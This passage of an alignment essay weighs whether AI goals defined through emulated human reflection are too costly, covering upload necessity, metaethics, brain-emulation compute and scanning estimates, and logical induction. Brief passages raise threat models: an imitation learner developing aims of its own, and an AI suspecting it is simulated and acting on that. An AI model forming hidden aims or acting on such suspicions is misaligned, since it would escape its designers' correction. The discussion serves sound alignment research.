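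- **Weak upload necessity**: for a typical person, it is very difficult in practice to build a smarter agent aligned to her that is not built around an emulation of her, explicitly or implicitly.
- **Strong upload necessity**: it is impossible to build a perfectly aligned successor that is not an emulation.

Wyeth admits that the strong version is a very strong claim but finds it reasonably plausible. The weak version matters more for the cost objection, because a slightly imperfect AI could still be well worth having.

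His example is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI infers a person's goal from her behaviour while working towards it. Suppose such an AI works for Ruth. At first it only orders flour, and a short list of her habits is enough. Later it manages her savings, negotiates with the council and helps to choose a school for her daughter. Each task raises new questions about what she would want, so the AI's model of her keeps growing. According to weak upload necessity, if the AI succeeds, the model has probably become a full emulation.

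Wyeth grants that the model could omit some things, such as how the person bends her wrist when she flosses. This concession may be larger than he intends. If the AI can leave out the control of Ruth's wrist, it can perhaps also leave out her balance, her digestion and much of her eyesight. The result would be less than an emulation and might need much less computation. We can't tell from the example how much the AI could leave out.

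He knows of no airtight mathematical argument on either side. He would like to see one similar to the good regulator theorem, a result in control theory that, roughly, anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. But such a theorem might show only that an aligned AI must contain *some* model of the person, and a coarse one could be enough.

Ordinary life also seems to offer counterexamples, since parents look after children and friends look after each other without emulating anyone. Wyeth replies that parents create much of the agreement by shaping their children's values, and that friends are close to the extent that they simulate each other in detail. The reply about friends doesn't help him much because a friend's brain has no room to run a second complete brain, so friends must look after each other using coarse models. However, friends are roughly equal in power and can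 correct each other's mistakes, which Ruth could not do with a far more capable AI.

Wyeth is more hopeful than Porter about premise 4, because he thinks an emulation need not wait for a perfect brain scan. He would train a neural network from scratch to imitate one person. At first the network would receive up-to-date recordings of the person's brain, along with what the person saw and heard, which would make each action easy to predict. He would then make the brain recordings more and more out of date. A network that receives Ruth's brain activity just before she reaches for the flour only has to read off a decision she has already made. If its latest recording is several minutes old, it has to work out the thinking in between, and Wyeth hopes it will do this by thinking as she does.

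Wyeth thinks the brain recordings matter because predicting a person can require *more* computing than emulating her. One run of an emulation produces one answer that Ruth might give, whereas a predictor has to assign a probability to each possible answer. If she is equally likely to support or oppose the law, estimating that probability from repeated runs would take about 2,500 of them for a typical error of one percentage point. Training an imitator to assign probabilities could therefore produce something more intelligent than the person it imitates, with aims of its own. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, examine several arguments for dangers of this kind and reject them. Wyeth is less sure about very large neural networks. He notes that the extra computing is unnecessary if what the network knows fully determines the person's behaviour, since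 one run then gives the only possible answer, and that detailed recordings bring the task closer to that case.

Nobody can carry out the plan yet. Wyeth conceded in the discussion that present imitation learning is not faithful enough and that the resulting models do not generalize well enough to new situations. Another participant objected that people keep learning for years, whereas a network trained only to imitate them does not. If the designers let it keep learning, its values might change in ways that the safety arguments for imitation don't cover. Any model of Ruth's long reflection has the same problem, because it has to learn as she would. Wyeth also expects emulations to use computing power less efficiently than ordinary AI systems, so even a successful project could fall behind its competitors.

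### If values exist only as the outcome of reflection

Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, asked in the comments why any other kind of aligned successor should be impossible. Dai suspected that the answer lay in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what values are and whether there are facts about them. Dai's older post *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* lists positions ranging from the view that there are facts about what everyone should value to the view that there are no normative facts at all, not even about what is rational. The dispute was about two positions between these extremes.

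Suppose Ruth prefers a quiet street to cheap deliveries, cheap deliveries to a low rent, and a low rent to a quiet street. Her preferences are circular, so no option is best. On Dai's third position, there are no facts about what everyone should value, but there are facts about the right way to turn muddled attitudes into consistent preferences. The correct rule might be to drop the weakest preference in the circle. An AI that knew this rule would need to know Ruth's three preferences and how strong they are, but it would not have to simulate her thinking them over, so upload necessity would be false.

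On the fourth position, no such facts exist. Ruth can only think about what she wants until she makes up her mind, and what she settles on is right for her because she settled on it. Dai suggested that emulating her would then be the only way to build an aligned successor. This makes the case for upload necessity much stronger but doesn't quite prove it, because Ruth's reflection could determine the answer without being the only way to discover it, just as someone can estimate how many primes lie below a huge number without counting them.

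Wyeth replied that the fourth position was basically right. He added that a person's values may be about as complex as the person's mind, so that "you pretty much have to execute the human's mind to evaluate their values exactly". This claim covers only exact evaluation, and it is also doubtful that complex values can be evaluated only by running the mind. A telephone directory for a large city is long and has no simple pattern, but looking up one number takes seconds. Similarly, Ruth's values might take as many pages to write down as her whole mind, yet an AI might be able to answer most questions about them by reading a few of those pages.

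Dai allowed an exception for people whose values are mostly simple, such as a strict utilitarian who wants everyone's preferences satisfied. Most people, though, care especially about themselves and those close to them, which he thinks makes their values much more complex. For example, he wants to solve mathematical problems himself and would not be content for someone else to solve them. He admitted that an AI could perhaps *refer* to him much more simply than it could describe him, which is what a defining computation is supposed to achieve, but he saw no easy way to construct the reference. He could see how to build a model by imitation, but he was sceptical of that too, because learned models have often failed in situations unlike those they trained on.

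Wyeth also doubted that a person's values always converge. This is Dai's fifth position, that reflection may end differently depending on whether someone drank coffee beforehand or which argument they heard first. An emulation of Ruth would then give one verdict after coffee and another without it, and neither would better represent what she really values. With more computing power, the AI could find the range of verdicts, but it could not identify a correct one because none would exist.

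Dai challenged Wyeth on whether anyone should base a safety plan on a disputed metaethical assumption, since a different assumption supports the opposite conclusion. If there are correct rules for repairing muddled preferences, an emulation might be unable or disinclined to discover them, so for many people a perfect successor might not be an emulation. Wyeth answered that his plan did not depend on the assumption, because it was meant to prevent extinction and the uploads would have plenty of time for philosophy once the immediate danger had passed. Dai feared what mistaken uploads might do in the meantime with the resources of whole stars.

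Two months later Dai made the general point in *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics*. Cryptographers learn early not to rely on ciphers they invented themselves, because they have seen how easily others break them. Philosophers rarely see their ideas refuted so clearly, so they can stay overconfident for longer. In the comments Dai recommended explaining why a safety scheme would turn out at least acceptably under each metaethical position that people find plausible. The cost objection fails an equivalent test, because its second premise is much weaker if there are correct rules for repairing preferences.

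*Is metaethics unnecessary given intent aligned AI* argues that if people had an AI that did what they intended and was at least as good as they are at metaethics, they could tell it to do the thinking they would otherwise do themselves. Following someone's present intentions is easier than learning what they would value after long reflection, so an early AI might manage it without emulation, which counts against premise 1. But if users tell the AI to reach the conclusions they would have reached, it again has to predict their thinking.

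## What it would cost to run the simulations

Porter invented his shortfall of 10⁹, but several researchers have estimated how much computing a human brain would take. They count in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and measure a computer's speed in FLOP/s, or operations per second. Estimates for one brain thinking at normal speed run from roughly 10¹³ to 10⁴³ FLOP/s. If the lowest estimate is right, a chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020 could do the arithmetic for a simulated Ruth. If the highest is right, simulating her would be far beyond any existing computer.

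### How much detail a simulation needs

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave the widest range of estimates in their 2008 roadmap, *Whole brain emulation*. They listed eleven levels of detail at which a program could represent a brain. For most levels, they calculated the operations needed per second by multiplying the number of things the program tracks by the operations each one takes per time step and by the number of steps per second.

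Neurons communicate by spikes, brief electrical pulses that pass to other neurons through junctions called synapses. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses, according to the roadmap. Programs at the levels that need less computation follow only these signals, while programs at the levels that need more also follow the chemistry behind them.

| Level | What it assumes matters | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) |
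|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | The average activity of about 10⁸ groups, but not the timing of single cells | 10¹⁵ | 50 |
| Spiking neurons | Which neurons connect, how strongly, and when each one fires | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 |
| Electrophysiology | Also the voltages, currents and ion channels (pores that let charged atoms through) in each small section of a neuron | 10²² | 10,000 |
| Metabolites | Also the concentrations of about 100 chemicals in each section | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ |
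| Single molecules | The position and movement of every molecule | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |

Two of these figures don't match the factors given for them. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, noticed that the spiking neuron estimate should be 10¹⁹, not 10¹⁸, because it assumes 10¹⁵ synapses, ten operations per step and 1,000 steps per second. The electrophysiology estimate of 10²² allows 10³ operations for each of 10¹⁵ sections at each of 10⁴ steps per second, but the roadmap gives 10³ as the number of operations per millisecond, which would make the total 10²¹. Sandberg and Bostrom offered all of these as order-of-magnitude estimates, so a factor of ten changes little.

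The choice of level matters far more, and it depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. A program that imitates an ordinary computer can copy the bits and ignore the exact currents in the circuits, because the currents make no difference as long as every bit comes out right. This doesn't work for a turbulent fluid, where small eddies change the large flow and nobody can predict it without following the eddies. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain resembles the computer at some level above single atoms, and they say emulation is infeasible if no such level exists.

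In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop in Oxford, most participants expected the right level of detail to lie between spiking neurons and metabolites. Two were more optimistic, and two thought early emulations might have to include some details of protein structure. John Fiala thought a program would need at least the spiking level to capture what is specific to an individual brain, and others thought it would need electrophysiology. An AI needs those specifics to predict Ruth in particular. However, Carlsmith suspects strong selection effects in who attended, and a poll of interested experts is weak evidence on an untested question.

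Some evidence suggests that simulations can leave out chemistry. The roadmap reprints a comparison of single-neuron models by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which represents the ion channels, takes 1,200 operations per simulated millisecond and can reproduce 19 of the listed features of real neurons' firing. Izhikevich's own model, which has only two variables, takes 13 operations, about 90 times fewer, and reproduces 21. But the comparison leaves out the neuron's branches and synapses, which require most of the computing.

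### Matching a brain and copying one

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for the estimate he wrote for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He thinks a computer with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could probably match the brain's performance on cognitive tasks if it had the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that this would take more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

Part of the gap between his figure and the roadmap's comes from how often each synapse is computed. The most common method in the studies he reviews multiplies 10¹¹ neurons by 10⁴ synapses each and by about one spike per second, and allows roughly one operation for each spike that crosses a synapse. This gives 10¹⁵ operations per second. A simulation at the roadmap's spiking level instead performs ten operations on every synapse 1,000 times per second, whether or not a spike has arrived. This multiplies the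 total by 10,000, which accounts for the whole difference between 10¹⁵ and the corrected figure of 10¹⁹.

The two works also address different questions. Carlsmith asks what it takes to turn the same inputs into equally good outputs, such as reviewing a scientific paper as well as an average reviewer. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough for a new one but not the fewest that would work. He explicitly leaves out whether the system continues any particular person's identity. A program could match human performance on every task he lists and still give a different answer from Ruth's about the ban on cars.

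Even so, his figure may be relevant to Ruth. Her brain presumably does about as much work per second as her neighbour's, and differs from it mostly in the information it holds, such as the strengths of its synapses. That information takes memory to store and effort to obtain, but perhaps few extra operations. If so, a model of Ruth might also run at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s once somebody had the right information in the right form, though nobody has shown that it would.

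Eric Drexler reached a similar answer by a separate method. He compared AI systems for narrow tasks, such as recognizing speech, with the parts of the brain that do comparable work. He concluded, as quoted in AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, that computers with about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s exceed the brain's basic functional capacity. This estimate also concerns matching the brain's abilities, not copying a particular person.

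People who build brain models today give higher estimates. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons estimates that simulating a neuron and its synapses takes 1 to 10 million operations per second. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so simulating all of them would take about 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, close to the roadmap's estimate for a spiking model.

Computing prices have fallen more slowly than the more optimistic projection in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap. The roadmap extended two price trends, and $1 million would buy 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by 2019 on the faster trend and by 2042 on the slower one. At the chip prices Carlsmith gives for 2020, $1 million bought about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

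### Five hundred years for one person, ten minutes for everyone

Porter imagined simulated researchers who think for 500 subjective years, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ seconds, before they advise the AI. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, simulating one person for that long would take 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. As of September 2025, the largest published estimate of the computation used to train a single AI model was about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and later training runs have probably been larger.

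Hibbard's poll requires much less simulated time per person but includes everyone. If each of 8.2 billion modelled people spends ten minutes on a plan, a third of the half hour assumed earlier for the council's laws, they spend about 4.9 × 10¹² seconds in total. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per person, one plan takes about 5 × 10²⁷ operations. Polling a random sample of 1,000 people instead would take 6 × 10²⁰ operations.

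| FLOP/s for one brain | One person, 500 years | Compared with the 2025 training run | Everyone, ten minutes, one plan | 1,000 people, ten minutes, one plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | About 3% of it | 5 × 10²⁷ | 6 × 10²⁰ |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.6 × 10²⁸ | About 30 times as much | 5 × 10³⁰ | 6 × 10²³ |
| 10²² | 1.6 × 10³² | About 300,000 times as much | 5 × 10³⁴ | 6 × 10²⁷ |

If Carlsmith's central figure is right, a company that could afford the training run could also afford to simulate 500 years of Ruth's thinking about thirty times. A large national project might manage the simulation at the spiking level after some further progress in hardware, but nobody could afford it at the electrophysiological level.

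Sampling reduces the cost of the poll more than any plausible improvement in chips would. Polling everyone on a single plan would take ten times the operations of the training run, even at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per person. With a sample of 1,000, the AI could poll people on all of the roughly one million versions of the council's law for 6 × 10²⁶ operations, about the size of that one training run. Hibbard's design requires a rating for every future the AI considers, but the AI does not have to consider them all in equal detail, so it could first use a coarse model to discard the laws that almost nobody would like. Polling the sample on only the best hundred would then take 6 × 10²² operations.

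These totals leave out the body and surroundings that a simulated person needs. Based on figures in the roadmap, a simulated body with realistic muscles might take about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and convincing surroundings for all the senses several times that. Sandberg and Bostrom call this a minuscule fraction of the computing for the brain, which is true at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and above. At 10¹⁵, it would add roughly 50%. Ruth could answer a short poll in a crude virtual room with a desk, but the roadmap says emulated people might need convincing surroundings for their long-term mental health, which could matter over 500 years. The table also leaves out the calculations that people in Christiano's design would run on their unlimited computer, which have no upper limit, and the computing that Hibbard's agent would use to predict the futures it asks about.

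### More chips do not shorten the wait

Ruth's later thoughts depend on her earlier ones, so a computer must finish simulating her 399th year of reflection before it can work out the 400th. Her verdict would therefore take time however many chips were available, and a total count of operations leaves out this delay. If the emulation runs a thousand times faster than a living brain, 500 subjective years take half a year. A second computer of the same size could simulate another person in the meantime, or simulate Ruth considering a different question, but it would not produce her first answer any sooner.

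The number of steps in each simulated second also limits how fast a single emulation can run. At the roadmap's spiking level, each second of Ruth's life takes 1,000 steps. To run her a thousand times faster than life, the computer must finish each step in one microsecond, including the time its chips need to exchange spikes. Light travels 300 metres in a microsecond, which limits how far apart the chips can be. At the electrophysiological level, the steps are ten times shorter, so light covers only 30 metres. A molecular simulation needs 10¹⁵ steps per simulated second. Even if a computer finished one step every nanosecond, the simulation would run a million times slower than life, and Ruth's 500 years would take 500 million years.

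Existing machines are nowhere near the microsecond. According to Schons, researchers have tested a basic model the size of a human brain on about 14,000 graphics chips, and it ran 120 times slower than real time, limited by the speed of the connections between chips. At that pace, 500 subjective years would take 60,000 years. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, which Schons led (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), concludes that memory and the links between chips, rather than arithmetic, are now the main hardware limits for brains the size of a mammal's. It estimates that simulating a whole mouse brain needs only about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which a single modern chip can supply, but needs one to two terabytes of memory, while the best chips hold 0.288 terabytes.

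This limit affects Christiano's design much more than Hibbard's. Hibbard's agent could hold any number of ten-minute conversations in parallel, and at a thousandfold speed-up each would last 0.6 seconds. On the slow human-scale model, each would take 20 hours, which is tolerable for a decision that can wait a day. Christiano's design relies on long reflection, which parallel computing speeds up only if the work can be divided. Five hundred copies of Ruth could each study a different question for a year and share their findings. Together they would do 500 years of reading, but each copy would have only a year in which to change her mind.

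### Getting the emulation in the first place

All the figures so far apply only if somebody already has a working model of Ruth. The standard way to build an emulation starts with a connectome, a complete map of the connections between neurons. Researchers preserve a brain with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, photograph them with an electron microscope and have software trace each neuron from slice to slice. People then correct the software's mistakes. This destroys the brain, so researchers can map Ruth's only after she has died.

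The price of mapping a neuron has fallen steeply. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first connectome, of the roundworm *C. elegans*, cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and that recent work on zebrafish larvae costs around $100 per neuron. Mammalian neurons are larger and more complicated in shape, and Schons puts the cost for mice at more than $1,000 per neuron. At $100 per neuron, a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and at $1,000 it would cost $86 trillion. To map one person's brain for $1 billion, researchers would have to cut the price to about one cent per neuron.

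Images of a mouse brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres take up about one exabyte (a million terabytes), and images of a human brain would take up 2,000 to 2,800 times as much. Compression can shrink such data by up to 128 times, which still leaves roughly 16 to 22 exabytes for one person.

Complete brain maps exist only for very small animals. The FlyWire project mapped an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses, and proofreading the map took 33 person-years. At the same rate per neuron, proofreading a map of a human brain would take about 20 million person-years, although newer software makes far fewer mistakes for people to correct.

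The largest dense map of mouse brain tissue, published by the MICrONS consortium in 2025, covers one cubic millimetre of the visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. It contains some 120,000 neurons and 523 million automatically detected synapses. Proofreaders have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. The largest human sample is also about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, and proofreaders finished checking 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

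### What a wiring map leaves out

A finished map would show which of Ruth's neurons connect, but not how strongly one affects another. Electron microscope images reveal little about which chemical a synapse releases, which receptors detect it, or which ion channels a neuron has. They also don't show neuromodulators, chemicals that spread through the brain and change how whole groups of neurons behave. Researchers have identified more than 100 signalling peptides in the zebrafish brain and can track very few of them in a living animal. Zanichelli and colleagues say nobody yet knows which of these details an emulation needs.

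Recordings of living brains could supply some of what the map lacks. MICrONS is valuable mainly because the researchers first recorded about 75,000 neurons in the same mouse for nearly 20 hours while it viewed images, so they could compare what a neuron did with how it was wired. But the most complete recordings so far cover only about 80% of an animal's neurons at once, in zebrafish larvae, which are transparent. In mice the figure is one or two percent, and in humans it is practically zero. Schons thinks recording a whole mouse brain may not be possible until late this century, if ever. The lack of such recordings affects both Christiano's design, which begins with a detailed recording of a living brain, and Wyeth's plan to train a network on one.

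The roadmap proposes that simulating a brain would require only a modest understanding of how it works. Researchers would collect the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts affect one another, and thought would emerge from a correct simulation even if nobody knew how. That remains possible in principle, but nobody can yet reliably infer what a neuron does from its structure. At present, researchers with a map of the brain but no recordings of its activity would largely have to guess the local rules.

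Learning is a further gap, and a serious one for any proposal based on reflection. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that an emulation whose synapses never changed would probably be severely confused and unable to form new long-term memories. Ruth could still answer a quick question about parking, but she couldn't learn from a year of reading about air pollution, because she would forget each report soon after she finished it. To emulate her reflection, the modellers also need the rules by which her synapses change over decades. But in every species, the longest recordings of brain activity are at least a hundred times shorter than the animal's life.

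### What existing simulations can do

| Brain | Size of the model | Speed or computer | How it compares with the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 neurons and a virtual body | Well within a laptop's capacity | A few behaviours, often inaccurate |
| Fruit fly, 2024 | 127,400 neurons, over 50 million synapses | Within a laptop's capacity | 91% of 164 predictions correct |
| Mouse visual cortex, 2020 | About 52,000 neurons | A small part of one brain | Firing resembles recordings that the modellers used to tune it |
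| Human-sized, 2005 | 10¹¹ neurons, 10¹⁵ synapses | 27 processors, 4.2 million times slower than life | A test of scale, with no particular brain as its model |
| Human-scale, recent | Simplified neurons | About 14,000 graphics chips, 120 times slower than life | A feasibility test |

The fruit fly model is the most impressive of these. Philip Shiu and colleagues took the connections from FlyWire and gave every neuron the same simple rule for when to fire. They then adjusted a single number, the strength of all synapses, until simulated sugar sensors had the right effect on a neuron that extends the fly's mouthpart. The model predicted which other neurons would respond to tastes and to touches on the antennae, and what silencing particular cells would do. Experiments on real flies confirmed 91% of 164 predictions. The model left out direct electrical connections between neurons and neuromodulators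 beyond simple excitation, and every neuron was silent until stimulated.

So a model built from a wiring map and one adjustable number can predict some behavior surprisingly well. But the tests concentrated on the circuits for feeding and grooming, which biologists already understood well, and the model had no body. The *State of Brain Emulation Report*, which has Shiu among its five authors, describes these results as encouraging. Correctly predicting whether a fly will extend its mouthpart within a fraction of a second is little reason to expect a similar model of Ruth to reach her opinion of a traffic law.

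Results from fish are mixed on whether a model of one individual needs data from that individual. One group used the wiring of a single zebrafish larva to model the circuit that holds the eyes steady, and the model correctly predicted the pattern of activity in 20 others. That circuit seems to be much the same in every fish. Another group trained a network to forecast activity across the whole brain of one fish, and found that training it first on two other fish did not help. This was a first attempt on a new dataset, so the method may be the reason, rather than differences between fish. Human values probably have both shared and individual parts, and an AI could learn only the shared part from someone else's brain.

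Izhikevich's human-sized simulation of 2005 shows that a high neuron count can be misleading. His computers could not store 10¹⁵ connections, so the program regenerated them each time it needed them. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days. The method works for studying how large networks behave, but it can't represent Ruth, because her memories are stored in her particular connections.

The roundworm is the best evidence that simulating a brain is difficult for reasons besides computing power. At Schons's upper figure of 10 million operations per second for each neuron, simulating all 302 of the worm's neurons would take about 3 × 10⁹ FLOP/s, which any laptop can manage. Biologists have had the wiring diagram since 1986 and now have complete maps of at least ten worms. Yet nobody has built a simulated worm that behaves like a real one across a wide range of situations.

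### Which part of the objection the numbers support

Simulating people takes too much computing only at the finer levels of detail. If simulating spiking neurons is enough, computers are at most a few steps of progress from being able to run one person's long reflection, and on Carlsmith's figure they already can. Porter's objection is as strong as he made it sound only if the simulation has to follow proteins. If his shortfall of 10⁹ is measured against Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that does about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, the simulation would need 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP/s, which falls among the roadmap's protein levels. The number of queries in Hibbard's design adds significantly to the computing needed, but sampling removes most of the increase.

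The difficulty of scanning brains gives much better support to premise 4, which says that emulation will be out of reach when the AI must first act well. Researchers can map and partly simulate a fly's brain, but they have mapped only a fifth of a percent of a mouse's and can't say which details they would need to collect from a human's. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, simulated many possible futures of the technology and found that the main obstacle varies among them. In his model, emulations that arrive early tend to be less detailed, and later ones are more likely to have been delayed by a lack of computing power. He gave a significant chance of success before 2064, provided that emulation is feasible at all. A capable AI could speed up the neuroscience, but it would need an acceptable goal to pursue in the meantime.

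Scanning costs apply only to designs that start from a brain. Hibbard's agent learns its models by observing and talking to people, so it would not need to slice anyone's brain or pay $100 per neuron. If such coarse models proved accurate enough, the AI could consult a model of Ruth long before anyone could upload her.

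## Whether an AI can know the result without running the simulation

If the AI could find out Ruth's verdict without simulating her, the price of chips and the state of brain scanning would matter little. Participants in the 2012 LessWrong discussions of Christiano's design thought the AI could do this by reasoning about the likely output of the program that defines its goal. It would begin with rough guesses and improve them as it became more capable. One participant noted that people can make educated guesses about what they will think tomorrow, and was suspicious of the idea that a powerful AI couldn't make similar guesses. He saw the program's output as the answer to a mathematical question, and expected a powerful AI to be better than a human at answering such questions.

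According to this reply, the AI can act well without knowing Ruth's conclusions exactly, even if only an emulation would get them exactly right.

### Acting on an estimate

The essay *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a possible world w, written U(w), as how good its author would judge w to be after an idealized process of reflection. A powerful AI should then choose the action a that makes this quantity as large as possible:

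E[U(w) | do(a)]

Here do(a) means that the AI takes action a, and E is the expected value, an average over the possibilities weighted by their probabilities. An AI that can't run the reflection doesn't know which world would follow from the action or what the verdict on that world would be, so it has to average over both.

Suppose an AI is meant to act on the verdict Ruth would reach after 500 years of reflection, and must plan for the distant future without simulating any of her thinking. It knows that she loves her daughter, that people nearly everywhere object to being killed, and that further thought rarely leads anyone to want humanity dead. It therefore estimates only a one in 10,000 chance that she would conclude everyone should die. It is much less sure about her views on population ethics, the branch of philosophy that asks, among other things, whether more people would be better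 than fewer but happier ones. Philosophers still disagree about this after decades of work, so the AI divides the remaining probability equally between the two answers. The ratings below, from 0 to 100, are invented.

| Plan | If Ruth would favour fewer, happier people | If she would favour more people | If she would want everyone dead | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create a small, very happy population | 100 | 40 | 0 | 70 |
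| Create as large a population as possible | 30 | 100 | 0 | 65 |
| Keep people safe and leave the question open | 90 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Kill everyone | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.01 |

The AI keeps people safe and leaves the question open, although it has no idea which answer Ruth would reach about population. Its ignorance would do more harm if it had to choose between the first two plans immediately, because it could easily pick the one she would like less. The limit on the ratings also matters. If there were a 1 in 10,000 chance that Ruth wanted everyone dead, and she could rate a world at 1,000,000 in that case, killing everyone would have an expected rating of 100 and would beat every other plan. Hibbard's scale from 0 to 1 prevents this, and in a later exchange Christiano also imagined the simulated person scoring each action between 0 and 1.

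In another discussion, a critic of the design objected that nobody can say what counts as a valid approximate prediction without first specifying the goal in some other way. A forecaster that got 99% of Ruth's verdicts right might still get the most important ones wrong. Christiano replied that he had always assumed it would be infeasible to predict a very long deliberation exactly. The AI would choose the action with the highest expected value given its uncertainty about the verdict, and would care about accurate prediction only as a means to that. It would therefore already have a reason to think hardest about the mistakes that would do the most harm.

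The AI still needs evidence about the verdict, and the computation that defines it is only mathematics that doesn't mention a bakery. One defender of the design says the AI has to work out roughly what the definition describes. Once it recognizes that the program describes a woman who lives across town, it can watch her or ask her. People can reason about what she would conclude, so an equally capable AI should be able to as well.

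The same defender had doubts about this inference. To learn about a program by watching a living person, the AI has to assume that its own surroundings also come from a fairly simple program. It may then suspect that somebody is simulating it, perhaps with perverse motives, and act on that suspicion. The inference also works only if the simulated reflection goes as the designers expect. If the simplest program that fits the recording isn't really Ruth, or if centuries in a simulation drive her mad, the AI's knowledge of the living Ruth will mislead it. Nobody could correct the error, because although the AI can check its predictions of what Ruth will say the next day, it can't check a prediction about her 500th year of reflection.

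Reasoning about the result can avoid an endless regress that simulation runs into. Christiano wanted the simulated people to be free to simulate the AI. If the AI tried to learn Ruth's answer by simulating her, it would have to simulate Ruth simulating the AI simulating Ruth, and so on without end. *acausal normalcy*, an online post about how agents can reach agreements by reasoning about each other, points out that two agents can write arguments or formal proofs about each other far more efficiently than they can run nested simulations. An argument can refer to the other agent's argument without containing a full copy of it.

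### Why ordinary probability is not enough

A proof is the most reliable way to learn what a program will do without running it. FairBot, a program that researchers use to study cooperation between programs, cooperates with another program if it can prove that the other will cooperate in return. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, notes that such programs only distinguish between what they have proved within their budget and what they haven't. An AI with the same limitation would know almost nothing about Ruth's verdict, because hardly anything about a simulated brain has a short proof. It would need a way to assign different probabilities to claims it can't prove, such as 99.99% to one and 50% to another.

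This is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the result of a fully specified computation that one has not carried out. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with a computer whose program is known. Someone may be unsure of the output because they didn't see the coin toss that determined the input. They may also know the input and still be unsure, because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd and they haven't worked it out. They could resolve the uncertainty about the digit just by thinking, but the uncertainty about the coin only by observation. An AI that is to serve Ruth will usually face both kinds. It may not know how strong some of her synapses are, and even if it knew all of them, it would not know what she would conclude after 500 years of thought.

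Ordinary probability theory handles the coin but not the digit. One of its laws holds that if A implies B, B is at least as probable as A:

Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B)

Let B be the claim that the program simulating Ruth ends by supporting the ban on cars. If B is true, it is a mathematical truth, so any statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. By the laws of probability, B must then be at least as probable as 1 + 1 = 2, which is certain. If B is false, the same argument shows that its negation is certain. A reasoner who obeyed these laws perfectly would therefore already know Ruth's verdict and the result of every other computation. Philosophers call this logical omniscience, and no physical machine has it.

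Replacing the law with something better is difficult. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) examines several natural ways of assigning probabilities to statements in a language that includes arithmetic. It shows that the resulting probabilities cannot be defined in arithmetic, so no program can compute them. The most natural way of weakening the requirements makes the probabilities definable, but still not computable. Any method a machine can use has to give up something that seems reasonable.

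### Betting on computations that have not finished

Garrabrant and his colleagues found a method that a machine can carry out. They treat beliefs as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner's price for "the simulated Ruth ends by supporting the ban" is 62 cents, the reasoner assigns it a 62% probability. The prices change with each round of the calculation, called a "day". A separate process slowly proves theorems, which settles some of the bets.

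Traders buy and sell shares at these prices. A trader is any strategy that a program can compute in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days so far. Roughly, the reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader can make unlimited profits over time while risking only a limited amount. This condition weakens an older one in probability theory, under which nobody at all should be able to construct a set of bets guaranteed to take the reasoner's money. The older condition requires logical omniscience, because anyone who knows a mathematical fact that the reasoner doesn't can win money from the reasoner by betting on it.

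For example, suppose the AI has enough compute to simulate Ruth for an hour at a time, and on 95% of questions her opinion after an hour matches her opinion after five minutes. If the market sells shares in "her opinion stays the same" for 70 cents, a trader can buy one for every new question. Each share pays 95 cents on average, for a profit of 25 cents, and the trader can repeat this indefinitely. The market has to be one where no trader can do this, so the price must rise towards 95 cents. The reasoner then has a good estimate for the next question before anyone has simulated Ruth's answer to it.

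The algorithm has to prevent any trader from winning. For every trader, there are prices at which it would make no trades, because its strategy treats them as correct. The algorithm goes through a list of all the traders, adding more each day to a "supertrader" that combines their trades. It then sets prices at which the supertrader makes no trades.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that many desirable properties follow from the market condition alone:

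- If a program only ever produces outputs within a certain range, a logical inductor learns this in good time, without waiting for each run to finish.
- If nobody can efficiently predict the late digits of π, it learns to give about 10% probability to the claim that a particular late digit is a 7.
- It learns that mutually exclusive claims, such as that Ruth finally supports the ban and that she finally opposes it, should have probabilities that add up to no more than 1.
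- It learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones.

An AI with the last property has a reason to choose plans like the one that leaves the population question open, because it expects to understand Ruth's verdict better later. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper by the same researchers, adds that logical inductors can learn from empirical observation as well as from proofs, given enough time to think. This matters because most of the evidence about Ruth's verdict would come from watching people.

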